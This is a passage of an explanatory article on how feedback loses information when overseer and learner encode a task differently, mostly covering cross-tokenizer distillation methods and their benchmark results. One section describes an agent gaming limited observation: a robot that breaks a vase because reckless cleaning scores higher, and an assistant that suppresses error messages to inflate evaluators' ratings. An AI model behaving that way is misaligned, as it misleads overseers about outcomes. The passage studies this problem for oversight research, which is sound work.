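# What supervision loses when overseer and model represent the task differently

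## How a supervision signal depends on the overseer's representation

Machine-learning systems learn much of their behaviour from feedback. An overseer marks an answer, scores it or supplies a better one, and a training procedure adjusts the model to improve its later answers. The overseer may be a person, another model or a small program that reads the model's internals, and its feedback is the supervision signal. No overseer takes in everything about a situation. A person notices some features of an essay and misses others, and a camera records only what is in view. A system's representation is the set of distinctions it uses to encode its input. When the overseer's representation differs from the learner's, the learner can miss part of what sensible feedback conveys or link it to the wrong feature of the input.

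### Where the feedback comes from

In supervised learning, the overseer supplies the right answers. The training data pair each input with an output, and training adjusts the model until it gives those outputs a high probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a question about the capital of the United States, with "Washington, DC" as the expert's response. The expert is typically a person, but can also be a large, well-trained model.

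Distillation uses a model as the overseer. A strong teacher model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a student model trains to match those probabilities. *ACTD* (2026), a paper on distillation between mismatched models, traces a common form of this objective to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In the "on-policy" variant, the student writes the text and the teacher gives feedback on each piece of it. Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) contrasts this with training on a reward for the final result, which doesn't show which steps went wrong.

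Many of the qualities people want from a model have no answer key, but people can still tell which of two replies they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model, called the policy, against the reward model's scores. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and its training assumes that a person prefers reply a to reply b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when a scores 1 higher than b.

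A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a named concept from a network's activations, the long lists of numbers the network computes while processing an input. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study a controller that reads a few features of a language model's activations and decides whether the model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse.

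### Tokens, next-token distributions and KL divergence

A language model receives text as tokens, which a tokenizer produces by splitting the text into pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. "Learning" may be one token, though Zeng and colleagues describe "learn" plus "-ing" as the more common split. Different model families split text differently. In an example from *SimCT* (2026), a paper on distillation, one tokenizer splits "happy" into "hap" and "py", and another splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y", so the two versions have no token in common.

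At each step the model produces a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it.

To train a student on a teacher's distribution, one needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

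KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)], with the sum running over all tokens t.

The KL divergence between the teacher's distribution P and the student's distribution Q is zero when they agree on every token and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the divergence of teacher from student is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19. Swapping the two models gives about 0.22, so the order matters. The calculation also needs P(t) and Q(t) for the same token t. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) points out that the divergence is therefore well defined only when the teacher and student have the same vocabulary.

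### Same encoding, same feedback

Write x for a situation, including everything about it that matters, and f(x) for the overseer's encoding of it. The overseer computes its feedback from f(x), because it has nothing else to go on. So if f(x) = f(x′), the two situations receive the same feedback, however different they are in fact. (If the overseer is erratic, they receive the same distribution of feedback.)

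Li and Shen show how much such a collision can increase the loss of a controller, which faces the same restriction. They take two requests to SmolLM2, a small language model. One asks for help with an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other involves fabricated documents. The controller sees only two on/off features, and both requests come out as 00. On their loss scale, which is derived from human ratings, helping has a loss of 0 for the first request and 0.8 for the second, while refusing has a loss of 0.525 and 0.1. Helping with the first and refusing the second would give an average loss of 0.05. But the controller can't tell the requests apart, so it must treat them alike, and its best option is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. Li and Shen chose this pair by hand as an illustration, so the gap between the two averages is larger than usual. Across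 their full samples of 80 and 96 cases, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.12.

Information theory has a general version of this. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about A, and it is zero if the two are independent. Let V be what the learner ought to find out, say the true value of an outcome, let X be the situation and let S be the supervision signal. Information about V reaches the learner along the chain V → X → f(X) → S, in which each link depends only on the one before it. The data-processing inequality then states:

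I(V; S) ≤ I(V; f(X)) ≤ I(V; X).

Processing a signal cannot add information about V that the signal lacks. If f maps two inputs to the same value, no method of scoring f(X) will let the overseer tell them apart.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the inequality to human feedback, which it treats as a chain from a person's values to an inner judgment to the label the person gives. Cao uses this to derive a lower bound on the learner's error. In the simplest case, the learner must pick the right one of M equally likely targets, the person can convey at most C bits about it, and the error rate is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. With 1,024 targets and 4 bits, the learner is wrong at least half the time. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the bound. This holds in Cao's set-up because each label concerns a freshly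 drawn target, so extra labels help the learner decode the person's messages but do not add information to each message. Someone who could ask the person ten different questions about a single target might get more than 4 bits.

### Lost, misplaced and spurious

A distinction is lost when the overseer's representation, or a conversion on the way to the learner, erases a difference that matters to the task. For instance, some distillation methods drop the probability the teacher gives to tokens they cannot match in the student's vocabulary (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*). *SimCT* proves that merging pieces of text and adding up their probabilities can lower the KL divergence between student and teacher but never raise it. Suppose the student gives three pieces probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the teacher gives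 them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The divergence of student from teacher is about 0.18. If the first two pieces are merged, both models give 0.6 and 0.4, so the divergence is zero and the student gets no signal to correct the difference.

A misplaced signal is correct feedback that is applied to the wrong token, feature or concept in the learner. One family of distillation methods sorts both models' probabilities by size and matches them rank by rank, so the teacher's support for one word can raise the student's probability for an unrelated word. Human feedback can be misplaced too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it, so approval they meant for grasping reinforced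 hovering instead. The video had also lost the distinction between the two, which shows that a misplaced signal can overlap with a lost distinction. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the general problem to the robot's interpretation of feedback, because the robot treats the person's judgment as if it came from the robot's own representation.

A spurious signal reflects the overseer's encoding and is irrelevant to the task. Tokenizers split runs of spaces differently, and in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feedback on such runs in code reflected these differences instead of the teacher's predictions. The share of the student's programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%.

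### A cleaning robot

A robot cleans a room with a vase in it. A clean floor is worth 1, and an intact vase is worth another 2. The overseer records only whether the floor is clean and assumes the vase survives half the time. It therefore scores a clean floor at 1 + ½ · 2 = 2 and a dirty floor at 0 + ½ · 2 = 1.

| Outcome | True value | Overseer records | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, vase intact | 3 | clean | 2 |
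| Clean floor, vase broken | 1 | clean | 2 |
| Dirty floor, vase intact | 2 | dirty | 1 |
| Dirty floor, vase broken | 0 | dirty | 1 |

The robot can clean carefully, which succeeds 80% of the time and always spares the vase, or recklessly, which always succeeds but always breaks the vase. Careful cleaning earns 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 1 = 1.8 in feedback, and reckless cleaning earns 2.0. In true value, careful cleaning is worth 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 2 = 2.8, and reckless cleaning is worth 1.0. A procedure that maximises feedback therefore picks the reckless policy, which raises the score by 0.2 but lowers the true value by 1.8. This happens even though the overseer values the vase at twice the floor and its guess of one half is sensible for someone who knows nothing about the robot.

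Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the general case. Their evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened and compares behaviours by their expected value under that belief. If each situation always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns that expected value and trains a policy to maximise it. In one of their examples, an assistant that installs software can suppress error messages, and an evaluator who overestimates the chance that a log without error messages means success rewards the suppression. They call it "deceptive inflation" when, compared with the best policy, the evaluator overestimates the trained policy by more and scores it higher. This definition does not require intent, and reckless cleaning meets it because the overseer overrates its outcome by 1 and underrates both careful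 outcomes by 1.

Even if the learner knew exactly what the overseer sees and assumes, it could not work out the true values in this case. Suppose the vase is worth any number v instead of 2. The overseer then scores a clean floor at 1 + v/2 and a dirty one at v/2, so the difference is 1 whatever v is. An overseer who treasures the vase therefore makes the same comparisons as one who does not care about it. Lang and colleagues call what the comparisons leave undetermined the "ambiguity". They also give a case in which it vanishes, so the problem depends on the task and the overseer's beliefs.

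A better-informed belief helps but introduces another problem. Suppose the overseer knows both policies and thinks them equally likely. A dirty floor now proves that the robot was careful, so the overseer gives it a score of 2. A clean floor leaves a 4/9 chance that the robot was careful, so it scores 1 + 2 · 4/9, or about 1.89. Careful cleaning averages 1.91, slightly more than the other policy. But because a dirty floor scores higher than a clean one, a robot that left the floor alone and knocked over the vase would receive the full 2. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy the robot was following would avoid this problem and could give correct feedback without observing anything, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

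### Random error and lack of skill

Feedback can also be wrong because labellers make mistakes. If a labeller flips each comparison with probability ε, whatever its content, then a reply that should win a share p of its comparisons wins (1 − 2ε)p + ε instead. At ε = 0.2, a share of 90% becomes 74%. The better reply still wins, and with enough comparisons the learner can estimate the 74% accurately and work back to the 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training loss that includes such a correction. The correction divides by 1 − 2ε, so it fails at ε = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise. Even without a correction, moderate noise does limited harm. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with a quarter of its training labels corrupted at random scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, competitive with its noise-free counterpart. At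 full corruption it scored 0.532, close to chance.

None of this protects the vase. Suppose the overseer reverses a fifth of its comparisons between clean and dirty floors. After a million labels, the learner has recovered the score difference of 1 very precisely, but it still prefers reckless cleaning.

Inconsistency among real labellers does not always cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had cancelled out, the averages would have stayed roughly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe annotators who understand the word "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may well give the same answer when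 asked twice, so a consistency check would not reveal the difference, and more labels from the same people would only measure it more precisely.

Lack of skill is harder to separate from a gap in representation. Lang and Forré distinguish an evaluator who cannot see all of a behaviour from one who sees it all but lacks the skill to judge it, such as a person who reads an attempted proof and cannot tell whether it is correct. Li and Shen offer a way to separate the two by splitting a controller's excess loss into three parts: the loss from missing information, which remains under the best possible rule; the loss from restricting the controller to a limited family of rules; and the loss from fitting the rule badly. Better training can reduce the third part and a wider family of rules can reduce the second, but only a change in the controller's input can reduce the first.

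To separate an overseer's lack of skill from the limits of its representation, we can imagine the best possible judge working from the same f(x). Whatever the judge improves was a matter of skill, and the remaining shortfall comes from the representation. The answer depends on how we define f. If f(x) is the text of a proof, it contains everything needed to check the proof, and a novice who fails lacks skill. If f(x) is what the novice takes in from the text, a sound proof and a subtly broken one have the same encoding, so even the best judge couldn't tell them apart. The second definition suits cases where a model knows things its overseers lack the concepts to understand, because rereading the text more carefully won't give them those concepts.

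## Distillation between language models with different vocabularies

The best teacher for a small language model often belongs to another model family. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) report in *X-Token* that Llama-3.2-3B scores 25% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, while the similar-sized Qwen3-4B scores 85%. Anyone training a smaller Llama model to do arithmetic would therefore prefer Qwen3 as the teacher. But the two families have different tokenizers, so the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is undefined. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen workarounds, which differ mainly in which part of the teacher's distribution they lose.

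### Two mismatches

The first mismatch is between the vocabularies. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer distillation method, reports that 85% of Llama 3.2's tokens have a counterpart in Qwen3. For Google's Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is twice as large, the share was only 36%. Even a high overlap can exclude tokens that are common in a particular task. Llama has a single token for every two- and three-digit number, whereas Qwen3 writes numbers digit by digit, so none of these 1,100 tokens has a counterpart. They are a tiny part of the vocabulary, but the token "10" alone occurs 1,228 times in the 1,319 reference solutions of GSM8K.

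The second mismatch is between positions. Suppose both models read "There were 201 cases". After "were", both predict what comes next from the same point in the text. Llama then reads "201" as one token and predicts the word after it, while Qwen3 reads "2" and predicts the next digit. From then on, the models' tenth or twentieth predictions are for different places in the text. The usual remedy is to divide the text into chunks wherever both tokenizers have a boundary. Yang and colleagues found that most chunks contain one token from each tokenizer, 98% of them for Qwen3 and Llama and about 90% for the pairs with Gemma.

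Finding the chunks can itself go wrong. Llama's tokenizer, unlike Qwen3's, inserts a start-of-text marker by default. Sreenivas and colleagues describe a Hugging Face training library's alignment procedure, which decodes both token sequences piece by piece and closes a chunk whenever the two strings are equal. The extra marker keeps the strings from ever being equal, so the procedure puts the whole text into one chunk. Sreenivas and colleagues instead use an algorithm that can skip a token for a fixed penalty, which limits the misalignment to the marker.

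A teacher's probabilities can also mislead a student where their token boundaries align exactly. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the prompt "111+11=12", which needs one more 2. Llama 3 has a token for "122", so its tokenizer never produces "12" followed by "2", and the model has learned to give "2" a near-zero probability there. A student that writes one character at a time and copies this prediction learns to avoid the right answer. The low probability comes from how the teacher's tokenizer groups digits, and the teacher may still be able to do the sum.

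### The number 201 under several methods

Suppose a student has a single token for "201", while its teacher writes 2, 0 and 1 as separate tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the digits before it. By the chain rule, the teacher gives "201" a probability of 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.648. Ideally the student would learn this probability, along with the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives.

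The simplest method avoids the problem by training on the teacher's text alone. The teacher writes answers and the student's tokenizer splits them in its own way, just as a reward model can re-encode a policy's text. The student sees "201" as the correct token and learns nothing about the remaining 0.352 of the teacher's probability. Repeated sampling could in principle recover this information, since about 648 in 1,000 samples would contain "201", but sampling that often at every position takes too much compute. Training on text alone is still a respectable baseline. Wang and colleagues trained one small student from each of three teachers, and with one of them, GLM-Z1-9B, training on text beat all three existing distribution-matching methods they tried.

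Universal logit distillation (ULD) uses rank matching, the comparison of sorted probabilities described earlier. At the start of the number, the teacher's largest probability is 0.9, and a student matches it equally well by giving 0.9 to "201" or to "banana". ULD therefore transfers only the sizes of the teacher's probabilities, without the tokens they belong to. In its published form, it also compares the models position by position, which leaves the second mismatch uncorrected. Later comparisons usually add chunks.

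Hugging Face's GOLD keeps the identity of tokens where it can. It applies the KL divergence to tokens with the same spelling in both vocabularies and rank matching to the rest. This looks like a sensible compromise, but it does something worse to "201" than ignoring it. Let P be the teacher's distribution and Q the student's. The first part of the loss is

L = Σ P(t) · [log P(t) − log Q(t)], with the sum running over matched tokens only.

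The token "201" is absent from the sum. But the student computes its probabilities with a softmax, Q(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), where z_t is its raw score for token t and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. A higher score for "201" therefore lowers the probability of every matched token and increases the loss. Sreenivas and colleagues prove that the derivative of L with respect to the score of an unmatched token u is

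∂L/∂z_u = Q(u) · M,

where M is the total probability the teacher gives to matched tokens. This is never negative, so this part of the loss can only push the score of "201" down, even when "201" is the next token in the text.

Suppose the student gives "201" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.1, while the teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.9 and the rest to other matched tokens, so M = 1. The derivative for "201" is 0.5. For a matched token it is Q(t) · M − P(t), which for "2" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The teacher's support for the number 201 therefore lowers the score of "201" and raises that of "2", a token that Llama's tokenizer would never use here. (GOLD also scales the teacher's probabilities by those of the later digits, which changes the sizes of the derivatives but not their signs.) The rank-matching part also pushes the probability of "201", the student's top unmatched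 token, towards zero, because the teacher's most likely continuations are digits, which are all matched, and so its list of unmatched probabilities starts near zero.

Approximate likelihood matching (ALM) compares the probabilities the two models assign to each chunk of the actual text. For "201", the teacher's target is 0.648, with 0.352 for everything else. This target is correct, but it doesn't show whether the 0.352 belongs to "200", "210" or an ordinary word. ALM discards the same information at the great majority of positions where both models use a single token and a full comparison would be easy.

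Sreenivas and colleagues instead project the student's distribution into the teacher's vocabulary. They build a matrix with a row for each student token. If the token has an exact counterpart in the teacher's vocabulary, its row puts a weight of 1 on that counterpart. Otherwise, the row divides the weight among the pieces into which the teacher's tokenizer splits the token, with each piece getting a tenth of the weight of the one before. The row for "201" has about 0.901 on "2", 0.090 on "0" and 0.009 on "1". The KL divergence then compares the teacher's distribution with the projected one, so probability on "201" counts mostly as probability on "2" and the downward push disappears. However, "201" and "207" become nearly indistinguishable, because their rows differ only in where they put the last 0.009. The student has to learn the last digit from the ordinary loss on the training text, which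 is used alongside the KL divergence. Equal weights on all three digits did worse in the paper's tests.

### Bytes as a common unit

Every tokenizer's output decodes to bytes, the units in which computers store text, so several methods compare the models at the byte level. A teacher's probability for a byte sequence is the total probability of all token sequences that cover it. In the sum that should end in 122, computing this means going back to the equals sign and counting the probability of "122" towards each of the bytes 1, 2 and 2.

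*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* gives the student a second output layer that predicts bytes and is removed after training. For "201", this layer receives the teacher's probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 directly. It has ten parallel parts, one for each byte of a token. Longer tokens therefore get feedback only on their first ten bytes, and the prediction for a token's second byte can't depend on its first. The student's normal output layer learns from the text and never receives the teacher's probabilities, so it benefits from the teacher only through changes to the layers beneath it.

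The results were mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student, the method scored 62.6% on the maths benchmark GSM8K, compared with 61.6% for ALM and 59.3% for training on text alone. These differences are within or close to the margins of error. On MATH, a harder benchmark, training on text alone did better, at 22.4% against 20.1%. When the same team gave a Llama model Qwen2's tokenizer and tried to restore its abilities by distillation, its instruction-following score fell from 66 to 31, while an older method that pairs tokens by spelling kept it at 63. The team concludes that distillation across tokenizers is still an open problem.

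Byte-Prefix Marginalization, from Wang and colleagues, needs no extra layer. It assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that its bytes start with. Suppose the teacher gives "the" 0.38, "then" 0.22 and "they" 0.12, and the student's vocabulary has only "the" of the three. The method adds these probabilities to give "the" 0.72. Probability that matches no student token goes into a separate residual category, so the total remains 1. If a student position falls in the middle of a teacher token, the method considers only teacher tokens that begin with the bytes already written, which solves the "122" problem.

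So far, the method assumes that student tokens are no longer than the teacher's. If the student has a token for "201", the prefix rule gives all 0.9 to "2" and nothing to "201", much as GOLD does. Wang and colleagues add a correction for student tokens that span several teacher tokens. It computes the chain-rule value, 0.648, and moves that much from "2" to "201", which leaves 0.252 on "2". If the student also has a token for "20", the correction gives it 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.648 = 0.072 and leaves 0.18 on "2".

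Some of the probability remaining on "2" still belongs on other student tokens, possibly those for 202 or 250. But the teacher has only processed the text as written, so its probabilities after "25" are unknown, and computing them would take another run of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the chain-rule value as a lower bound on the probability a spanning token should get.

Spanning tokens made up less than half a percent of positions in their experiments, even for the least similar pair of tokenizers, but one of them mattered a great deal. Their student has a single token that marks the end of its private reasoning, and a teacher's tokenizer may split the same characters into three. In their worked example, the teacher gives the three pieces probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, so the marker should get the product, about 0.60. Without the correction, it would get almost no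 probability, and training would teach the student never to stop reasoning.

The tokens that end a reply need another exception, because they have no content to match and the two models may use different ones. If the method compared them as literal characters, the teacher would give the student's stop token a very low probability, and training would push the student to keep writing. Wang and colleagues map all of the teacher's stop tokens to the student's own. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the share of maths contest answers that hit the length limit fell from 97% to 34%. It was between 49% and 62% with the competing methods that match distributions.

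### The numeral failure in training

Sreenivas and colleagues tested GOLD's treatment of numbers by training Llama-3.2-1B for 30,000 steps on the same data under several conditions. All runs included the ordinary loss on the text. GOLD and the projection method also used the same chunks, so the difference between their results comes from the distillation loss.

| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
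|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 5.48 | 32.05 |
| Text only, no teacher | 10.25 | 6.90 | 40.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B teacher, same tokenizer | 12.89 | 8.16 | 43.83 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, GOLD | 2.56 | 4.50 | 42.56 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, ULD | 14.56 | 4.04 | 40.34 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, projection | 15.54 | 7.96 | 44.67 |

With GOLD, a teacher model that was excellent at maths left the student worse at arithmetic than training without a teacher did, and worse than it had been before training. The same student improved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which fits the idea that the damage is specific to numbers. ULD ignores the identity of every token and still scored 14.56% on GSM8K, so Sreenivas and colleagues attribute the damage more to the split between matched and unmatched tokens than to rank matching. However, ULD did poorly on MATH, so it is not a good remedy.

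Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a second teacher, serves as a control because it has counterparts for all 1,100 of Llama's numerals. With it, GOLD reached 16.50% on GSM8K. GOLD also failed with another student, OLMo-2-1B, in shorter runs of 5,000 steps with the Qwen3 teacher, scoring 4.09% compared with 32.83% for projection. A variant that keeps GOLD's split but pairs more tokens scored 3.79%, so looser matching did not solve the problem.

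The projected student also beat the one whose teacher shared its tokenizer, by 15.54% to 12.89%. Because the Qwen3 teacher is more than three times as accurate as the Llama one, this result shows that a much better teacher can make up for what is lost in translating between vocabularies, not that the mismatch is harmless.

The size of GOLD's failure depends on training details. Yang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *X-Token*, repeated the comparison with a different way of finding chunks and a different divergence. GOLD then scored 11.68% on GSM8K, far from a collapse but still below the 14.71% of their student without a teacher. Projection scored 15.69%, only about one percentage point above that student.

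Projection can also fail. With a Gemma student and the Phi teacher, numbers again lack counterparts, and the student trained with projection scored 1.74% on GSM8K, compared with 10.77% without a teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues recommend auditing the vocabularies before training, then using projection if important tokens are unmatched and a GOLD-like loss otherwise. The audit requires knowing in advance which tokens matter, and under this rule the Gemma student should have been trained with projection, which failed.

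Tokens other than numbers are also at risk. The Gemma student scored zero on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, after GOLD training with either of Yang and colleagues' two teachers. It had solved 8% before training, and it solved 15% after training on text alone. Many of the unmatched tokens in these pairs combine punctuation or spaces with a line break, and Python depends on line breaks and indentation. Yang and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the zero scores but did not test it.

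### When matching is too exact

Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem with whitespace. Their first version of Byte-Prefix Marginalization matched spaces and tabs as carefully as other text. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the student's code improved for the first half of training. In the second half, the share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, the collapse mentioned earlier, although its maths stayed stable and its programs were still syntactically valid.

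The errors were in the indentation, which in Python determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition. Suppose a line begins with eight spaces. The student's tokenizer may use one token for all eight, while the teacher's may use one token for seven and attach the last space to the following word. When the teacher puts its probability on the seven-space token, it predicts the same indentation as the student. But the byte-level target shows a preference for a shorter indent, because seven spaces are a prefix of eight. On average, 73% of the target's probability at these positions was on the token the student had written, but at a quarter of them it was less than half. The student gradually lost its preference for the right depth, and block indentation errors rose to 84%.

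Wang and colleagues fixed this by ignoring the teacher wherever the student's token consisted only of spaces or tabs. This removed about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code, and an otherwise identical run ended with no block-level indentation errors. To check that whitespace was the cause, they also masked the same number of random non-whitespace positions. Correctness on training problems still declined late in that run and ended at 0.11, against 0.17 with the whitespace mask. Without any mask it fell below 0.06, so some of the benefit may have come from weaker feedback in general, but most of it depended on which positions were masked. ULD, GOLD and *SimCT*'s method, which do not match bytes exactly and so do not pass on this habit, showed no comparable collapse on the same data.

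With the mask in place, Byte-Prefix Marginalization did better overall than the alternatives. The student, Qwen3.5-2B, averaged 24.7% on six maths and coding benchmarks before distillation, and its three teachers averaged between 63% and 67%. The method closed 33.5% of the gap with Qwen3-32B, 43.9% with GLM-Z1-9B and 34.4% with MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 19.9% to 26.6% for the strongest alternative in each case. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage because they use the best of three divergences. With the default divergence, its lead over the strongest alternative shrinks to between 0.5 and 3.7 percentage points. None of the teachers shared the student's tokenizer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of vocabulary on the remaining gap from the effect of the student's small size.

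How well the teacher predicted a student's text was a poor measure of how much the student had learned. Wang and colleagues used this measure with GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, reasoning that it should easily predict text from a student that had learned from it. The student with the best score was collapsing into repetition, which any model can predict easily. When they instead measured how well each student predicted the teacher's text, this student came last.

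### When exact conversion is possible

Phan and colleagues show that distillation between some pairs of vocabularies need not lose anything. Their result applies to byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a tokenizer. It starts with single bytes and applies an ordered list of merges, each joining two existing tokens into a new one. If the student's vocabulary is built from only the first part of the teacher's list of merges, every teacher token breaks down into student tokens in exactly one way.

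In a toy example with the alphabet a and b, the student has one merge, which makes "ab", and the teacher has the same merge plus a second, which joins "ab" and "a" into "aba". The probability that the teacher's text begins with "a" and then "ab" in the student's encoding is the sum of the probabilities of the only two ways the teacher could have written it, which are "a", "ab" and "a", "aba". In general, the number of cases grows only linearly with the length of the text, and the calculation needs a fixed number of model runs per token. The student then gets a complete and exact distribution in its own vocabulary, so the ordinary KL divergence can be used again.

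The calculation is much harder in the opposite direction, where the student has merges that the teacher lacks. Whether "ab" remains a token now depends on what comes after it, since a following "a" may turn it into "aba". One has to subtract the probability of such continuations, which can depend on further merges. Phan and colleagues give a procedure that always finishes with the exact answer, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of extra merges. For two unrelated vocabularies, they convert the teacher to bytes, which is exact and takes little compute, and then build up to the student's tokens, which is exact only with that prohibitive amount of computation. In practice, they approximate the second step by following the most likely continuations. This takes about half a second for the probability of a single token, so they scored only five candidate tokens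 at each position. A Gemma student with a Qwen teacher rose from 52.3% to 55.6% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% using ALM.

Results were better for nested vocabularies. Phan and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 152,000 tokens to 32,000, which reduced its memory use by 12%, and distilled larger Qwen models into it. This student scored 63.0% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 63.2% scored by a student with the full vocabulary and the same teacher. It did worse on the coding benchmark HumanEval, scoring 47.6% against 52.4%. Because the conversion is exact, this loss presumably comes from the smaller vocabulary and imperfect training.

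Another way to make exact comparison possible is to change the student. Li, Zhang and Zong (2025), in *TokAlign*, replace its vocabulary with the teacher's before distillation begins. They split the same large body of text with both tokenizers, record which tokens tend to occur near each other, and pair each new token with the old token that keeps the most similar company. The new token starts from the old one's parameters, and as few as 5,000 training steps restore the model's performance. Distillation on full token distributions then did 4.4% better than training on the teacher's sentences. The student has to give up its tokenizer, however, which is no use to someone who chose the student for its tokenizer or wants to combine several teachers. (Other methods leave the vocabularies alone and learn a map between the models' internal representations.)

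### Methods from late 2026

*ACTD*, from August 2026, first tests what conversion loses by mapping a teacher's distribution into the student's vocabulary and back. The result differs from the original. *ACTD* traces much of the noise to the thousands of tokens to which the teacher gives very little probability. After the mapping, these small probabilities add up on student tokens that the teacher never favoured. *ACTD* therefore keeps only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, trains the student to match the teacher on those, and penalises any probability the student puts elsewhere.

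In *ACTD*, a small Qwen3 student averaged about 27% on five maths benchmarks with each of three teachers, against 23% to 25% with ULD and 22.5% with text alone. ALM did worse than text alone with every teacher. The student writes numbers digit by digit, so these experiments don't test the difficult case, where the student has a token for "201" and the teacher writes digits. The token would then fall outside the favoured set, and the penalty would lower its probability, as GOLD does.

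Common-Support Distillation (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) handles that case by building a list of events to which both models can assign a probability. At ordinary positions, the events are the tokens the models share. Where the student has the single token "201" and the teacher has the three tokens "2", "0" and "1", the method holds the teacher's first two digits fixed and varies the third. This gives ten events, "200" to "209", each with a chain-rule probability. In the running example, "201" gets 0.648. If the teacher's other guesses for the last digit are also digits, the other nine events share 0.072, which Byte-Prefix Marginalization would have left on shorter tokens. A residual event gets the remaining 0.28.

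The residual also repairs the one-way push in GOLD's loss. Write R_T for the probability the teacher gives to all events outside the list and R_S for the student's. If the loss is the KL divergence with the residual included, the derivative for an unmatched token u becomes

∂L/∂z_u = Q(u) · (1 − R_T / R_S).

This is negative when the teacher puts more probability outside the list than the student does, so training can now raise the probability of unmatched tokens as well as lower it. Training cannot distinguish among these tokens, because the teacher's distribution within the residual is lost.

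Yang and colleagues tried the same loss on four pairs of 1-billion-parameter students and teachers, and it worked for all of them without an audit of the vocabularies. On GSM8K, the Llama student with the Qwen3 teacher scored 21.3%, against 16.1% with ALM and 15.7% with projection. The Gemma student with the Phi teacher, for which projection had failed, scored 15.6%. Much of the benefit seems to come from the rare chunks in which the tokenizers disagree. These make up under 2% of all chunks for Llama and Qwen3, and the method counts each of them five times by default. Counting them once lowered the score to 19.7%, and counting them twenty times raised it to 23.2%.

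The advantage over ALM also held for larger students, though they were trained for less time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with the new method and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher averaged 56.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 54.6% without a teacher and 54.1% with ALM. On a version of the same Llama that already followed instructions, the new method had the higher average, but ALM scored higher on GSM8K, 79.8% to 76.5%. The evaluations were mainly in English, where tokenizers tend to agree more than in other languages.

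## Distillation between networks of different architecture

The KL divergence can directly compare a student and teacher that share a vocabulary, but the two may process their input very differently. A transformer teacher can look back at every word of a document, while some students keep only a fixed-size summary of it. Such a student gets correct feedback on questions whose answers it may no longer have in memory.

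### How the architectures differ inside

A convolutional network, the older standard for images, slides small filters across a picture. Each feature in an early layer depends on a small patch, and later layers combine neighbouring patches into larger regions.

A transformer cuts its input into pieces and can compare distant ones in a single layer. For each position t it computes three lists of numbers: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. In a language model, the output at t is a weighted average of the values so far,

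o_t = Σ w_i · v_i, with w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ exp(q_t · k_j),

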